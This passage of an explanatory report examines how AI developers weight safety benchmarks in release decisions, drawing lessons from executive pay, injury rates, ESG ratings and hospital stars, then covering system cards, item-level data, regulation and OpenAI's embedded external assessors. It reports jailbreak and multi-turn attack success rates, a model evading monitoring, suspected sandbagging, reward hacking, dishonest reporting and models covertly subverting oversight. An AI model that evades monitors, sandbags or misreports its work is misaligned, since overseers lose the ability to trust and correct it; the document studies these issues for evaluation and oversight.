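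Readers still have to combine the results, and they may do it badly. Faisal's headline is about cheating, one of 17 subjects, and a company could just as easily advertise the one test its model leads. Readers also cannot simply average the results, because the models have not all been tested on the same things. Gray Swan lists 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra, nine for Sol and eight for Gemini 4 Neon. A model could have a better average just because it was not tested on something hard.

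FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, avoids averaging in another way. Its leaderboard, launched in July 2026, ranks models by how much it costs to find a reusable attack that gets past their safeguards in any of several dangerous fields. An attack counts if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. FAR.AI put the cost at roughly $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found no such attack on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put their cost at over $14,200.

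This fits the way safeguards fail, because an attacker needs only one method that works. But the $14,200 figure is uncertain. If success is equally likely at every point in a search, one search in 20 would find nothing after $14,200 even if the average cost were about $4,700. The ranking would also reward a model that refused everything, and it does not measure how much the answers would help a real attacker.

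### When the weights decide

A composite score always falls between a model's lowest and highest benchmark scores. The weights can therefore change the verdict only if some of those scores pass the release threshold and others fail it.

Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes tests in which Cisco researchers attacked 15 models with single prompts and with longer conversations. Against Gemini 3 Pro, about 18% of the single prompts and 73% of the conversations succeeded. If a developer allowed a weighted average failure rate of 30%, Gemini would pass only if conversations had less than about 22% of the weight. GPT-5.4 would pass with any weights, because its higher failure rate was just under 25%.

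How much the weights change a ranking depends on how closely the tests agree. The table shows the effect of changing the weights from 50/50 to 80/20 for three pairs of tests, rescaled to the same spread. The last column gives the correlation between the composite scores before and after the change. The closer it is to 1, the less the weights matter.

| Tests | Correlation between the tests | Correlation between the two composites |
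|---|---|---|
| HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test refusal | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Two unrelated tests | 0 | 0.86 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | −0.42 | 0.73 |

Even a large change in weights hardly affects an average of two similar refusal tests. It affects an average of refusal and over-refusal tests much more, because improvement on one often comes with decline on the other. Scores on capability benchmarks are usually more correlated with one another than scores on safety benchmarks are, so weights should generally matter more for a safety index than for an index of general ability.

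Other choices can still matter more than the weights. Help Net Security reports that switching on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast cut its failure rate in long conversations by more than 40 percentage points. If long conversations had half the weight and the single-prompt result stayed the same, that setting would move the composite by more than 20 points. Before debating weights, a committee should check that it tested the version people will use.

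### Weights without a formula

Developers could fairly reply that they seldom use a composite score to decide on a release. Kumari reports that OpenAI combines automated tests with expert reviews, while Google uses automated assessments and human red-teaming. Neither description includes an overall score. A committee can also consider how measures interact, which a weighted sum ignores. Suppose one model can answer 80% of dangerous questions and its safeguards fail 1% of the time, while another can answer 20% and its safeguards fail 10% of the time. Adding the figures makes the first model look more dangerous (81 against 30), but multiplying them, which is closer to how the harm would happen, makes it look safer (0.8% against 2%).

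A committee that uses no formula still makes the same trade-offs. If it prefers Astra to Sol based only on the two hacking tests, it is treating a supply-chain attack as less than 2.4 times as bad as an attack on the off-limits service. If its next decision implies that a supply-chain attack is at least five times as bad, the committee should be able to say whether its standard changed or something else about the second case mattered.

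Judgement can also work like an average, as when OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol despite its higher rate of objectionable behaviour, or like a veto, as when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Committee vetoes also produce false alarms. If any one of ten experts could stop a release, and each had a 5% chance of objecting to an acceptable model without good reason, the arithmetic would be the same as for ten tests.

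A committee could use the flip point without adopting a formula. Before discussing Astra and Sol, each member could write down how many attacks on the off-limits service are as bad as one supply-chain attack. If the answers ranged from 3 to 50, every member would prefer Sol on these two tests, so they would not need to agree on a number. If the answers ranged from 1 to 5, the members would know that they disagree about how serious the harms are, and more testing would not resolve that disagreement.

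## What disclosed weights have done in pay, workplace safety and ratings

AI developers seldom state the weights they give safety benchmarks, but companies and public bodies in some other fields have published their own weights for years. People who favour disclosure expect it to improve a measure because outsiders can object to poor choices. Developers who resist formulas expect people to pursue whatever earns the most points. The records of executive pay, workplace injuries, investment ratings and hospital ratings bear on both claims, although none provides a clean comparison between organisations that published their weights and otherwise identical ones that kept them private.

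### How a company reports a bonus formula

US listed companies explain their executives' pay in a proxy statement sent to shareholders before the annual meeting. The statement must describe each element of pay and the criteria behind it. It must also give performance targets and results if they were material to the decision, as Bebchuk and Tallarita explain in *The Perils and Questionable Promise of ESG-Based Compensation* (2022). But a company can leave out a target if publishing it would cause competitive harm, and it needs no numerical target for a goal that its directors judge qualitatively. Shareholders hold an advisory vote on the pay at least once every three years.

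In the hypothetical example below, a chief executive has a target bonus of $2 million and total pay of about $10 million. A lower injury rate is better.

| Measure | Weight | Target | Result | Payout on this measure | Contribution to the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 75% | $500 million | $520 million | 120% | 90% |
| Customer satisfaction | 20% | 80 | 80 | 100% | 20% |
| Injury rate | 5% | 0.8 | 0.9 | 50% | 2.5% |

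The contributions total 112.5%, so she receives $2.25 million. Missing the injury target cost her $50,000, or about 0.5% of her total pay. A shareholder who knew only the 5% weight could not have calculated that loss or known whether 0.8 was a hard target or one the company had already met the year before.

### AI goals in executive pay

Some companies have begun to reward executives for their use of AI. Pearl Meyer, a pay consultancy, reviewed about 2,500 proxy statements filed in 2026 and found that 58 companies, about 2%, included AI in their incentive plans (Haggerty, *AI in Incentive Plans*, 2026). Only 12% of the 58, about seven companies, used an explicit AI metric. Another 60% made AI part of a broader goal, such as modernising the company's technology, and at the other 28% directors considered it when assessing an executive's individual performance.

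A few companies disclose exact weights. According to Equilar's *AI as a Performance Metric*, the chipmaker Qorvo bases 20% of one long-term award on exploring and deploying AI tools that raise productivity. The network equipment maker Juniper Networks based 10% of its annual incentive on a goal of winning "the AI opportunity", which it linked to revenue growth.

These goals mostly reward adopting AI rather than making it safe. Haggerty found one organisation that expects an executive to set guidelines for AI use and manage the risks, but this is part of an individual assessment, so the directors use their judgement to rate the executive. He also warns that a metric based on deployment can pay executives for tools that nobody meaningfully uses.

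Disclosure did make it easy to see companies replacing environmental and social pay measures with AI ones. An industrial company in Haggerty's review replaced an environmental and social component of its bonus with an AI adoption metric worth roughly 5%. Ralph Lauren planned to replace citizenship and sustainability measures with AI measures for its 2026 fiscal year. Shareholders who dislike these changes can object to them specifically, which would be harder if both companies had said only that they reward "strategic leadership".

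Anthropic's prospectus describes a simpler arrangement. According to Financial Express (2026), the share awards that Dario and Daniela Amodei received in 2025 vest over time, and only once the registration for the company's stock-market listing takes effect. Mint (2026) reports that some of their 2026 awards depend on staying at the company and some on the listing. Neither account mentions a safety condition. The listing has since gone ahead, at $83 a share according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B* (2026).

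An award with no performance metric has no weights to publish, but it still creates an incentive because its value depends on the share price. Delaying a launch could lower that price, and so could a disaster after a hasty launch. Investors have some reason to prefer such awards to those based on a formula. A&O Shearman's *Rogue Wave Or Shifting Current* (2026) reports that Norges Bank Investment Management, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund, objects that boards often use their discretion to rebalance metrics partway through the performance period. A published formula is a weak commitment if directors can change the weights before the period ends.

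### Pay linked to environmental and social goals

Environmental, social and governance (ESG) goals have a longer record in executive pay. Bebchuk and Tallarita, both at Harvard Law School, read the 2021 proxy statements of the 97 US companies in the S&P 100 index. They found that 52.6% had used ESG goals in setting their chief executive's pay for 2020, but only 27.4% of those disclosed how much the goals counted. The usual weight was between 1.5% and 3% of total pay. The largest was 12.5%, at the electricity company Southern.

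The researchers then checked whether an outsider could judge the value of the goals. This required a clear and objective goal, a published result, and enough context to tell whether the goal was ambitious. Nine companies published both a target and a result for at least some of their goals, but only one, the energy company Exelon, met all three conditions. It measured how often and for how long its customers lost power. It explained the calculation, gave targets and results for three years, and stated that the 2020 targets matched the top quartile of its industry.

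The chemicals company Dow disclosed its targets and results but not its starting figures. It aimed for a workforce that was 28.4% women and reached 28.1%, and for a US workforce that was 25% ethnic minorities and reached 25.1%. If the figures had been the same a year earlier, the executives could have collected most of the money tied to these targets without changing anything.

Bebchuk and Tallarita also worry that clear goals could lead executives to neglect whatever the goals leave out. A chief executive with an emissions target could meet it without reducing pollution by selling the dirtiest plants to a private buyer and continuing to use their products. Many companies in the sample rewarded workforce diversity or fewer accidents, but none rewarded higher wages or better job security. Adding more goals would not necessarily help, since executives would still neglect whatever was hard to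 measure.

Ira Kay, a founder of the consultancy Pay Governance, wrote a rebuttal. The Center On Executive Compensation's *In Defense of ESG Metrics in Incentive Plans* summarises his view that boards take up these interests because investors press them to and a company's survival depends on it. His firm also reported that executives met ESG goals somewhat less often than financial ones, so moving part of a fixed bonus to ESG goals could reduce their pay. Bebchuk and Tallarita reply that the bonus may not stay fixed, because ESG goals can make a larger maximum seem acceptable. Kay's firm has an interest in the question because it advises companies on pay, but others can check its claim about success rates.

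Another reply is that the goals seem to work. *Feet to the Fire*, a Stanford paper, cites a 2023 study by Cohen and colleagues in which companies that linked pay to climate goals later reduced their emissions, with no effect on operating performance or share price. Bebchuk and Tallarita discussed an earlier version of the study, in which the link between lower emissions and higher variable pay was statistically significant only in Europe. They also point out that a company already planning to cut emissions might add the goal so that its executives get paid for the cuts. ProMarket describes research suggesting that how a company redesigns its rewards for ordinary financial results may affect its conduct as much as whether it adopts ESG goals.

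This research mostly compares companies with and without ESG goals, so it provides little evidence about the effect of publishing the weights. The clearest benefit of disclosure is that readers learned how small the weights were. They could not tell from the weights whether the targets were demanding, and most companies did not disclose even the weights.

The comparison with AI holds fairly well here, because a board setting its chief executive's bonus and a developer judging its own model both have an interest in a favourable answer. If a developer announced that honesty counted for 20% of its assessment, outsiders would still need to know the test's passing score and the results for the new and previous models. One large difference is that an executive who misses a goal with a 3% weight loses a little money, whereas a poor result on a test with a 3% weight may have no effect on a yes-or-no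 decision to release.

### Injury rates

The total recordable incident rate is the standard measure of workplace safety in the United States. Managers' evaluations often depend on it, and so does the choice of contractors. An injury is recordable if it needs more than first aid or leads to loss of consciousness, time off, restricted work or a transfer. The formula has been public for about half a century:

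rate = recordable injuries × 200,000 / hours worked

A hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours a year, so the rate is roughly the percentage of workers injured in a year. It has no explicit weights, so every recordable case counts equally, whether it is a cut that needs four stitches or a death.

Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, show how much of the rate can be luck. They treat injuries as rare, independent events, which gives the probability of seeing *N* injuries when the average is *λ*:

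P(*N*) = *λ*ᴺe⁻ᵞ / *N*!, where *γ* = *λ*

If many companies each have 100 employees and the same true rate of one injury a year, about 37% of them will have no injuries in a given year, 37% will have one, and 26% will have two or more. A client that hires only contractors with no injuries that year would reject nearly two thirds of them, though all are equally safe.

Larger companies are harder to rank than their published rates suggest. In one of the paper's examples, a company with seven injuries in 980,000 hours has a rate of 1.4 (95% Wilson interval 0.69 to 2.95), and another with 24 injuries in 6 million hours has a rate of 0.8 (0.54 to 1.19). If both companies had the same true rate, the smaller one would still have at least seven of the 31 injuries about 13% of the time. A company would need about 300 million hours of work, or 150,000 full-time employees for a year, to narrow the interval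 around a rate of 1.0 to between 0.95 and 1.05.

Bonuses can depend on smaller differences than these. Duke Energy, one of the companies in Bebchuk and Tallarita's sample, set a target of 0.37 injuries per 100 employees and achieved 0.33. At a company with 25,000 full-time employees, that would mean about 82 injuries instead of 92. If the true rate were exactly 0.37, such a company would do at least that well by chance in roughly one year out of seven.

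Hallowell and colleagues also analysed monthly records from ten construction organisations over 15 years. They concluded that changes in the rate were 96–98% random, that reasonable predictions needed at least 100 months of data, and that the rate had no discernible association with deaths. These findings need some caution. The paper reports 3.26 trillion hours of work, which cannot be right because it would require more than 100 million full-time employees across the ten organisations. Deaths are also so rare that a real association could be hard to detect. The confidence intervals, which do not depend on this data set, are enough to show that most companies cannot use the rate to compare years or contractors.

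Companies can also lower the rate without preventing injuries. They keep the records themselves, and Exponent (2023), a consultancy, lists underreporting and "case management" among the measure's problems. Case management can mean steering treatment so that an injury stays below the recordable level. In *Under-recording of Work-related Injuries and Illnesses* (2017), Fagan and Hodgson report that US government inspectors found record-keeping violations at close to half of the workplaces they visited between 2009 and 2012. In interviews, employees said the main reasons injuries went unreported were fear of reprisal and disciplinary programmes. The inspected workplaces were not a random sample of all workplaces, so the national rate of violations may well be lower.

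This is the best evidence here supporting the developers' fear of gaming, but it does not show that publishing weights causes it. An employer who knows that a low injury rate wins contracts has a reason to hide injuries whether the rate counts for 5% or 50% of the client's decision. The problem is that the employer both counts the injuries and gains from a low count. AI developers that run and grade their own tests are in a similar position, whether or not they publish their weights.

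Because the formula is public, researchers could calculate the rate's margin of error from two numbers that any company has. People have still misused the rate. Oguz Erkal and Hallowell (2023) write in *Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments* that nobody ever explicitly intended it for comparisons, yet it has dominated safety measurement for more than 50 years.

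Unlike a construction company, which cannot repeat a year, AI developers can avoid some of the noise by running a test thousands of times. But they have the same difficulty with serious harm after release, which they can only count as it happens. If fatal accidents have different causes from minor ones, as Hallowell and colleagues believe, developers should also be wary of treating a fall in small failures as evidence that catastrophic ones have become less likely.

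### Investment ratings

Investors buy ESG ratings to find out how well companies treat the environment, their workers and their shareholders. Raters often disagree about the same company. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six raters and found an average correlation of 0.54 between their ratings. Credit raters, who judge whether a borrower will repay, agree almost perfectly by comparison.

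To find out why, the researchers sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water use and labour practices. They estimated the weight each rater gave to each category and calculated how much of the disagreement came from each of three sources. The table also includes a comparable disagreement between AI safety indexes, but the percentages apply only to the investment raters.

| Source of disagreement | Example in investment ratings | Comparable case in AI safety | Share of disagreement between investment raters |
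|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | One rater judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by court cases | One test scores refusals by matching set phrases, another uses an AI judge | 56% |
| Scope | One rater counts lobbying and another ignores it | One index includes privacy and another leaves it out | 38% |
| Weight | Both raters count emissions, but one counts them more | Both indexes test cyber misuse, but one counts it more | 6% |

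Most of the six raters' disagreement would have remained even if they had all published their weights and agreed to use the same ones, because they mainly differed over how well a company was doing in a given category. They also showed a "rater effect", in which a company that did well in one of a rater's categories tended to do well in that rater's others. There is a similar pattern in the AI bias benchmarks whose gender and race scores agree with each other but not with other benchmarks' scores for the same kind of bias.

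The 6% figure greatly understates how much choices about importance matter. Leaving out a category amounts to giving it a weight of zero, so scope should be counted with weight, and together they account for 44%. The share could also be larger for AI, because weights matter more when models that do well on one test tend to do badly on another, as with refusal and over-refusal.

The researchers could separate these sources because they had the raters' individual indicator scores. They used those scores and the final ratings to estimate the weights. But nobody can work out a company's emissions score just from knowing that emissions count for 10% of its rating. If a rater will publish only its indicator scores or its weights, the scores are therefore more useful.

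Inferring weights from outcomes works less well for release decisions than for ratings. A rater scores hundreds of companies, which provides plenty of data for estimating its weights. An AI developer makes only a handful of release decisions a year, each with few possible outcomes, so many different weightings would fit all of them. There is therefore more reason to ask the developer to state its priorities.

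### Hospital star ratings

The US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs public health insurance for older people, rates hospitals from one to five stars. In the original formula, CMS chose the weights for broad groups of measures, giving 22% to patient safety, and a statistical model derived the weights within each group from the hospitals' results.

The model was based on the assumption that each group of measures reflected a single unobserved quality, so it gave more weight to measures that tended to rise and fall together across hospitals. A measure could gain weight because its relationship to the others had changed, without any doctor or official deciding that it had become more important for patients.

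Suppose a hospital is one unit better than average on measure A and one unit worse on measure B. If the model gives A 80% of the weight and B 20%, the hospital scores 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6 above average. If new data from other hospitals reverse those weights, it scores 0.6 below average, even though its own results haven't changed.

In 2018, CMS showed hospitals their new ratings in advance, and Rush University Medical Center in Chicago learned that it would drop from five stars to three. The hospital examined the rating model and found that most of the weight in the safety group had moved from a combined measure of patient-safety events to complications after hip and knee replacements. CMS postponed the release planned for that July. It used the model again in 2019, but replaced it in 2021 with a simple average of the measures within each group.

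This is the strongest case for publishing weights, since a hospital could trace a surprising result to its cause and make a specific complaint. Publishing only the 22% figure would not have been enough, because it stayed the same while the effective weights of individual measures changed a great deal.

The change made the ratings easier to understand and more stable, but it did not show that the new weights were right. A simple average gives a common, mild complication the same weight as a rare, deadly one in the same group. It also gives hospitals a steadier target, which is useful if they respond by improving care but harmful if they change how they record it instead. The old, unstable weights were a poor defence against gaming because they also prevented hospitals that wanted to improve from planning around them.

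AI researchers also derive weights from data. For *Safetywashing*, for example, Ren and colleagues built a single capabilities score from the combination of benchmark scores on which their models differed most. That is a reasonable way to summarise results, but if a developer used such a method in a release rule, a model could pass or fail because somebody had added other models to the comparison. Fixing the weights before each round of testing would prevent this. The hospital case is less helpful on secrecy, because CMS does not need to hide its measures for them to work.

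### Publishing the weights and keeping the questions secret

Injuries and surgical complications are new events each year, so a hospital that knows exactly how CMS counts infections is still measured on next year's patients. A fixed set of AI test questions can lose its value once developers are able to train on it. Publishing the questions therefore damages an AI benchmark much more than publishing the definition of an injury damages a construction safety measure.

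Publishing the weights need not have the same drawback. Keeping them from the public does little to prevent gaming, because the developer's own training team may already know them. New questions and graders who do not work for that team would help more, just as outside inspectors found injuries that employers had left out of their records.

Release decisions are rare, which makes it harder to tell whether the weights are any good. Companies pay bonuses every year, and CMS could compare thousands of hospitals before it changed its formula. If a developer's weights were so poor that one release in 20 led to a serious incident, the developer would still have about a 60% chance of making ten releases without one, and could easily take that record as proof that the weights were sound. It could learn more from near misses and results from withheld models.

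Mistakes may also be harder to undo in AI release decisions. A board can change next year's bonus formula, and CMS could hold back a set of star ratings while it examined them. A developer that releases an open-weight model and then finds a flaw in how it weighted its safety benchmarks cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded.

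## Can outsiders check a release decision from what is reported?

When a company cannot recall a model, outsiders have good reason to question the release decision before its consequences reveal any mistakes. To check the decision, they would apply the company's standard to the company's evidence and see whether they reach the same result.

Suppose a company reports that its new model resisted 97% of attacks and gives this as its reason for releasing the model. Readers cannot tell whether there were 100 attacks or 10,000, whether the company ran four other attack tests with worse results, or whether it tested the model behind a filter that some customers can switch off. They also cannot tell why the company considers 97% acceptable, whether 94% would have been enough, or whether the head of red-teaming objected.

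### What the system cards show

Developers publish most of their evidence in system cards. The table lists what a reader would need to check a release decision, with examples from OpenAI's publications on its recent models and release process.

| What a reader needs | What OpenAI has reported | What would complete the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Tests run and dropped | The tests in each card, and the retirement of two sets of prompt injection tests that recent models had saturated | A list of every test it planned, including any it abandoned or left out |
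| Version tested | The reasoning settings it used for safety tests and for capability tests | Results for each setting and set of safeguards that customers get |
| Sample size and uncertainty | Counts for some tests, such as 60 supply-chain attacks by GPT-6 Astra in 499 runs | Counts and margins of error for every test |
| The bar | Written definitions of "High" and "Critical" capability | The results that would have changed the verdict, including on behaviour such as dishonest reporting |
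| Reasons | Why it released GPT-6 Astra although the model could evade monitoring | How much worse the evasion would have had to be to stop the release |
| Dissent | Who advises on a release and who decides | Whether the advisers agreed, and whether the company's leaders followed their advice |

OpenAI's cards cover a wide range of subjects. For example, the October card *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has separate sections on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's restrictions), mental health, users under 18, obeying restrictions and deceiving users. If a later card left out one of these subjects, readers could ask why.

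It is harder to tell which version was tested. In an August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI explained that it runs safety tests, such as those for disallowed content, at the lowest reasoning settings because most people use the model that way. It runs capability tests at the highest setting to find the limit of what the model can do. Each choice makes sense for its purpose, but someone who uses the highest setting gets the measured capabilities and not necessarily the measured refusal rates. The difference in refusal rates between settings could be large in either direction, and it was large for Grok 4.1 Fast in Cisco's tests.

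The results in the card for GPT-6.2, released in November, were enough for an experienced reader to question OpenAI's biology classification but not to settle whether it was right. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High for AI self-improvement, the first model it had released to the public at that level, and that the accompanying GPT-6.2 Sol had not. It put both models at High for biology and chemistry. Mowshowitz noticed that results on the High-level biology tests had fallen slightly, while those on the Critical-level tests had risen a little. He doubted that the models belonged at Critical in biology but was not confident, partly because he worried that they might be sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly.

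Anthropic's cards raise similar problems. A reader who disagrees with the verdict on Claude Opus 5.5 and novel weapons has no passing score to cite. However, Anthropic disclosed in the card for Claude Opus 4.6 that it had relied on a staff survey, which gave critics a specific method to criticise.

Outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming published their objections to parts of its argument, so readers could compare their reasons with the company's. Internal disagreement is just as informative. A release that all nine advisers supported deserves more trust than one that passed five to four on the same scores, especially if the four included the people who ran the tests. Companies could publish a short minority opinion without naming its supporters.

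### Results for each question

A company that publishes its average score could also publish item-level data, meaning each model's answer to each question, that answer's score and the test conditions. The position paper *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that releasing this data in a standard format should be the default. Every benchmark run already produces the data, but testers routinely discard it after calculating an average.

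The invented example below shows two cases in which an old model and a new one answer the same 500 harmful prompts. Each model's failure rate is the same in both cases, but the evidence is quite different.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that both models fail | 20 | 0 |
| Prompts that only the old model fails | 10 | 30 |
| Prompts that only the new model fails | 0 | 20 |
| Old model's failure rate | 6% | 6% |
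| New model's failure rate | 4% | 4% |

If the models were equally safe, each prompt on which they differ would be equally likely to favour either one. Chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 10 to 0 about 1 time in 500, and one at least as uneven as 30 to 20 about 1 time in 5. The improvement is therefore much more convincing in case 1. In case 2, the new model also helps with 20 requests that the old one refused, and a release committee should find out what they were.

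With results from many models, researchers can also check the questions themselves. One common measure is discrimination, which shows whether the models that pass a question also tend to do well on the rest of the test:

rᵢ = corr(xᵢ, Σⱼ≠ᵢ xⱼ)

Here xᵢ is a model's mark on question i, and the sum is its total on all the other questions. A value near 1 means the question separates strong models from weak ones. A value near or below zero suggests that something may be wrong with the question, such as an incorrect answer key or ambiguous wording. The position paper calculated discrimination for 567 questions in MMLU, the broad knowledge test, using 66 models. One question had a discrimination of 0.84, but on some others, models that did well on the rest of the test did worse than weaker models.

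A safety tester should not delete every question with low discrimination. For example, results on a test's only question about nerve agents might not track models' general tendency to refuse. Deleting that question would make the test more consistent, but the test would no longer cover a serious risk.

Another check looks for groups of questions on which models succeed or fail together. The same researchers applied it to part of bAbI, a set of puzzles meant to test basic deduction. A typical puzzle states that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. The questions fell into three groups that closely matched the correct answers. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" were in one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" were in another. Models apparently differed in which animals they tended to name as well as in how well they reasoned,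 and this can't be seen from the average score.

The same method can also support a benchmark's validity. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the main groups seemed to reflect kinds of reasoning rather than school subjects, which fits its designers' aim of requiring more reasoning. This support is tentative because GPT-5 suggested what each group had in common, and the researchers then revised those suggestions.

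Stewart and colleagues needed each model's result on each prompt to show that HarmBench's copyright prompts behaved differently from the others. Such item-level data might also help with Mowshowitz's worry about sandbagging. A model that has become less capable should mostly miss the hardest questions, while one that fails on purpose might miss easy questions that weaker models answer correctly. But a model that chose its mistakes carefully could produce a normal pattern, so the check would be better at raising suspicion than at removing it.

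The position paper's researchers built OpenEval to show that a shared archive is feasible. It holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions, though the number of models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252. A developer with private test results for only its own models could still publish a comparison of its new model with the previous one, as in the table above.

### Leaks and misuse

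One worry is that developers will train on published questions. The position paper responds that a standard archive would help them find and remove such questions from their training data, and help outsiders investigate suspected cheating. This works best for developers that want to avoid the problem. For others, it is more useful to keep some questions private, check who gets access, or publish after a fixed delay, all of which the paper also suggests.

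The risk of misuse is a more serious obstacle to publishing item-level data from tests of dangerous capabilities. This data normally includes both the questions and the model's answers, and a correct answer about making a pathogen could be more dangerous than the question. Delaying publication would not help much, because instructions for growing a virus may still work in three years.

A developer could reduce both risks by publishing a table of passes and failures that identifies each question only by a code. Outsiders could still compare two models prompt by prompt, calculate each question's discrimination and find groups of questions with similar results. They could not see what the questions in a group had in common. With bAbI, they would have found three groups but not that the answers explained them. Reviewers with permission to read the questions could look for what each group shares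 and publish a general description.

Sharing the data from a single release takes modest work, because the developer has already generated the answers and only has to convert, check and upload the data. Combining data from many companies takes more ongoing work, since someone has to maintain the archive and persuade people to contribute. Even a perfect archive would show only how the reported tests went. Readers would still need to know about the tests left out, the threshold for release and the reasons for the decision.

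### What the law requires

Some reporting is now required. METR quotes provisions on thresholds from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and from Senate Bill 53, a 2025 California law.

A developer that signs the European code must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based on what the model can do. Developers may also consider how the model tends to behave or estimate the risk directly. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached, so that the developer always has a further warning threshold. If a model reached Critical in cybersecurity, as GPT-6 Astra did, a developer with only High and Critical levels would have to add another for that risk.

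The California law requires large frontier developers to publish, implement and comply with a framework that describes how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. A company that ignores its own published rule may therefore be breaking the law. But the developer chooses the thresholds, and the provision does not require them to be measurable, so a company could comply with a standard as vague as "meaningful uplift".

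These provisions concern a company's general rule more than the evidence for any one decision. They make the company's threshold easier to find and, in Europe, easier to apply, but a reader also needs test results to compare with it.

Courts can sometimes force a company to reveal more. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the break-in at Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". These are allegations. If the case proceeds, it could make internal records public, but only long after the decisions they describe.

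### Assessors inside OpenAI

Another way to check a company is to let a few outsiders see what the public cannot. OpenAI has done this in a limited form. It wrote in November 2025 that it had supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside testers examined subjects such as deception, hacking and the planning of laboratory work. These tests supplemented those that OpenAI's own framework required.

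Outside testers often received only the final version shortly before release. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) also observed that few organisations could test models rigorously and securely, and that they designed their studies inconsistently because technical standards were lacking. Two testers could therefore disagree because their methods differed.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may appear while a company uses a model internally. Others depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm. A tester who can only send questions to a finished model cannot examine the company's internal use or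 its procedures.

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same level of access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised the same. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would begin the work.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
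| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports, subject to redactions of confidential information |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests and monitors missed | Its findings, after OpenAI has redacted confidential information |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A report under its own editorial control, without results on internal-only models |
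| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, to find and fix unwanted behaviour | Findings as the work proceeds, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

In reinforcement learning, a developer trains a model by rewarding it for good results, which can also teach it to cheat. METR will be able to question versions of the model saved at different points in training and read records of its behaviour. OpenAI and METR also have a preliminary agreement on a broader test of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not yet settled its scope.

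Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a remit that resembles a safety case. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI assessing four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert oversight, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Because the claims are public before the work begins, readers will be able to see which ones Apollo could not confirm.

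### Transluce's review of the tests

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has the remit most relevant to validity because it will examine OpenAI's tests as well as its models. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will begin a six-week assessment in early December. They will examine how well the tests measure deception, manipulation and reward hacking. They will see selected unpublished tests, many records of earlier training and test runs, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. They can also run some of their own tests on a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally.

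This should let them look for gaps in a test both by reading it and by searching the records. Suppose that OpenAI's test of dishonest reporting covers only coding tasks. Transluce could see the omission by reading the test, then search the records for models that lied about research or office work. If it found many cases, readers would know that a good score on the test is weak evidence of honesty in general. If it found none in six weeks, that would be harder to interpret, because the selected material might not include the tasks where the problem occurs.

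Transluce is not taking payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI will cover the computing costs and provide equipment and workspace. OpenAI can reject members of the team over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. It also decides on requests for more access, and may ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. In return, Transluce can publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. The Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive the unredacted findings.

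The ban on publishing results about internal-only models also covers any model that OpenAI decides to withhold, because that model stays internal. The public report therefore could not include results from a case like GPT-6.1 Astra, and readers would see only how the tests performed on models that OpenAI released.

Transluce and OpenAI intend to conduct a longer assessment, of about eight weeks, in early 2027. In a post on the agreements, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's statement that this would include information on how test results inform release decisions. The two organisations have not finalised the details. If the terms allow Transluce to publish what it learns, outsiders would learn much more about OpenAI's unwritten weighting of test results than they have from any system card.

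### Objections to the access

Critics mainly object that this is much less than Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who pointed out that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. She values interviews because employees can point out what an assessor has missed.

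The rules on conversations could also discourage dissent. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest others. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive discussion. An employee who thinks the company ignored a bad test result might well stay quiet. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

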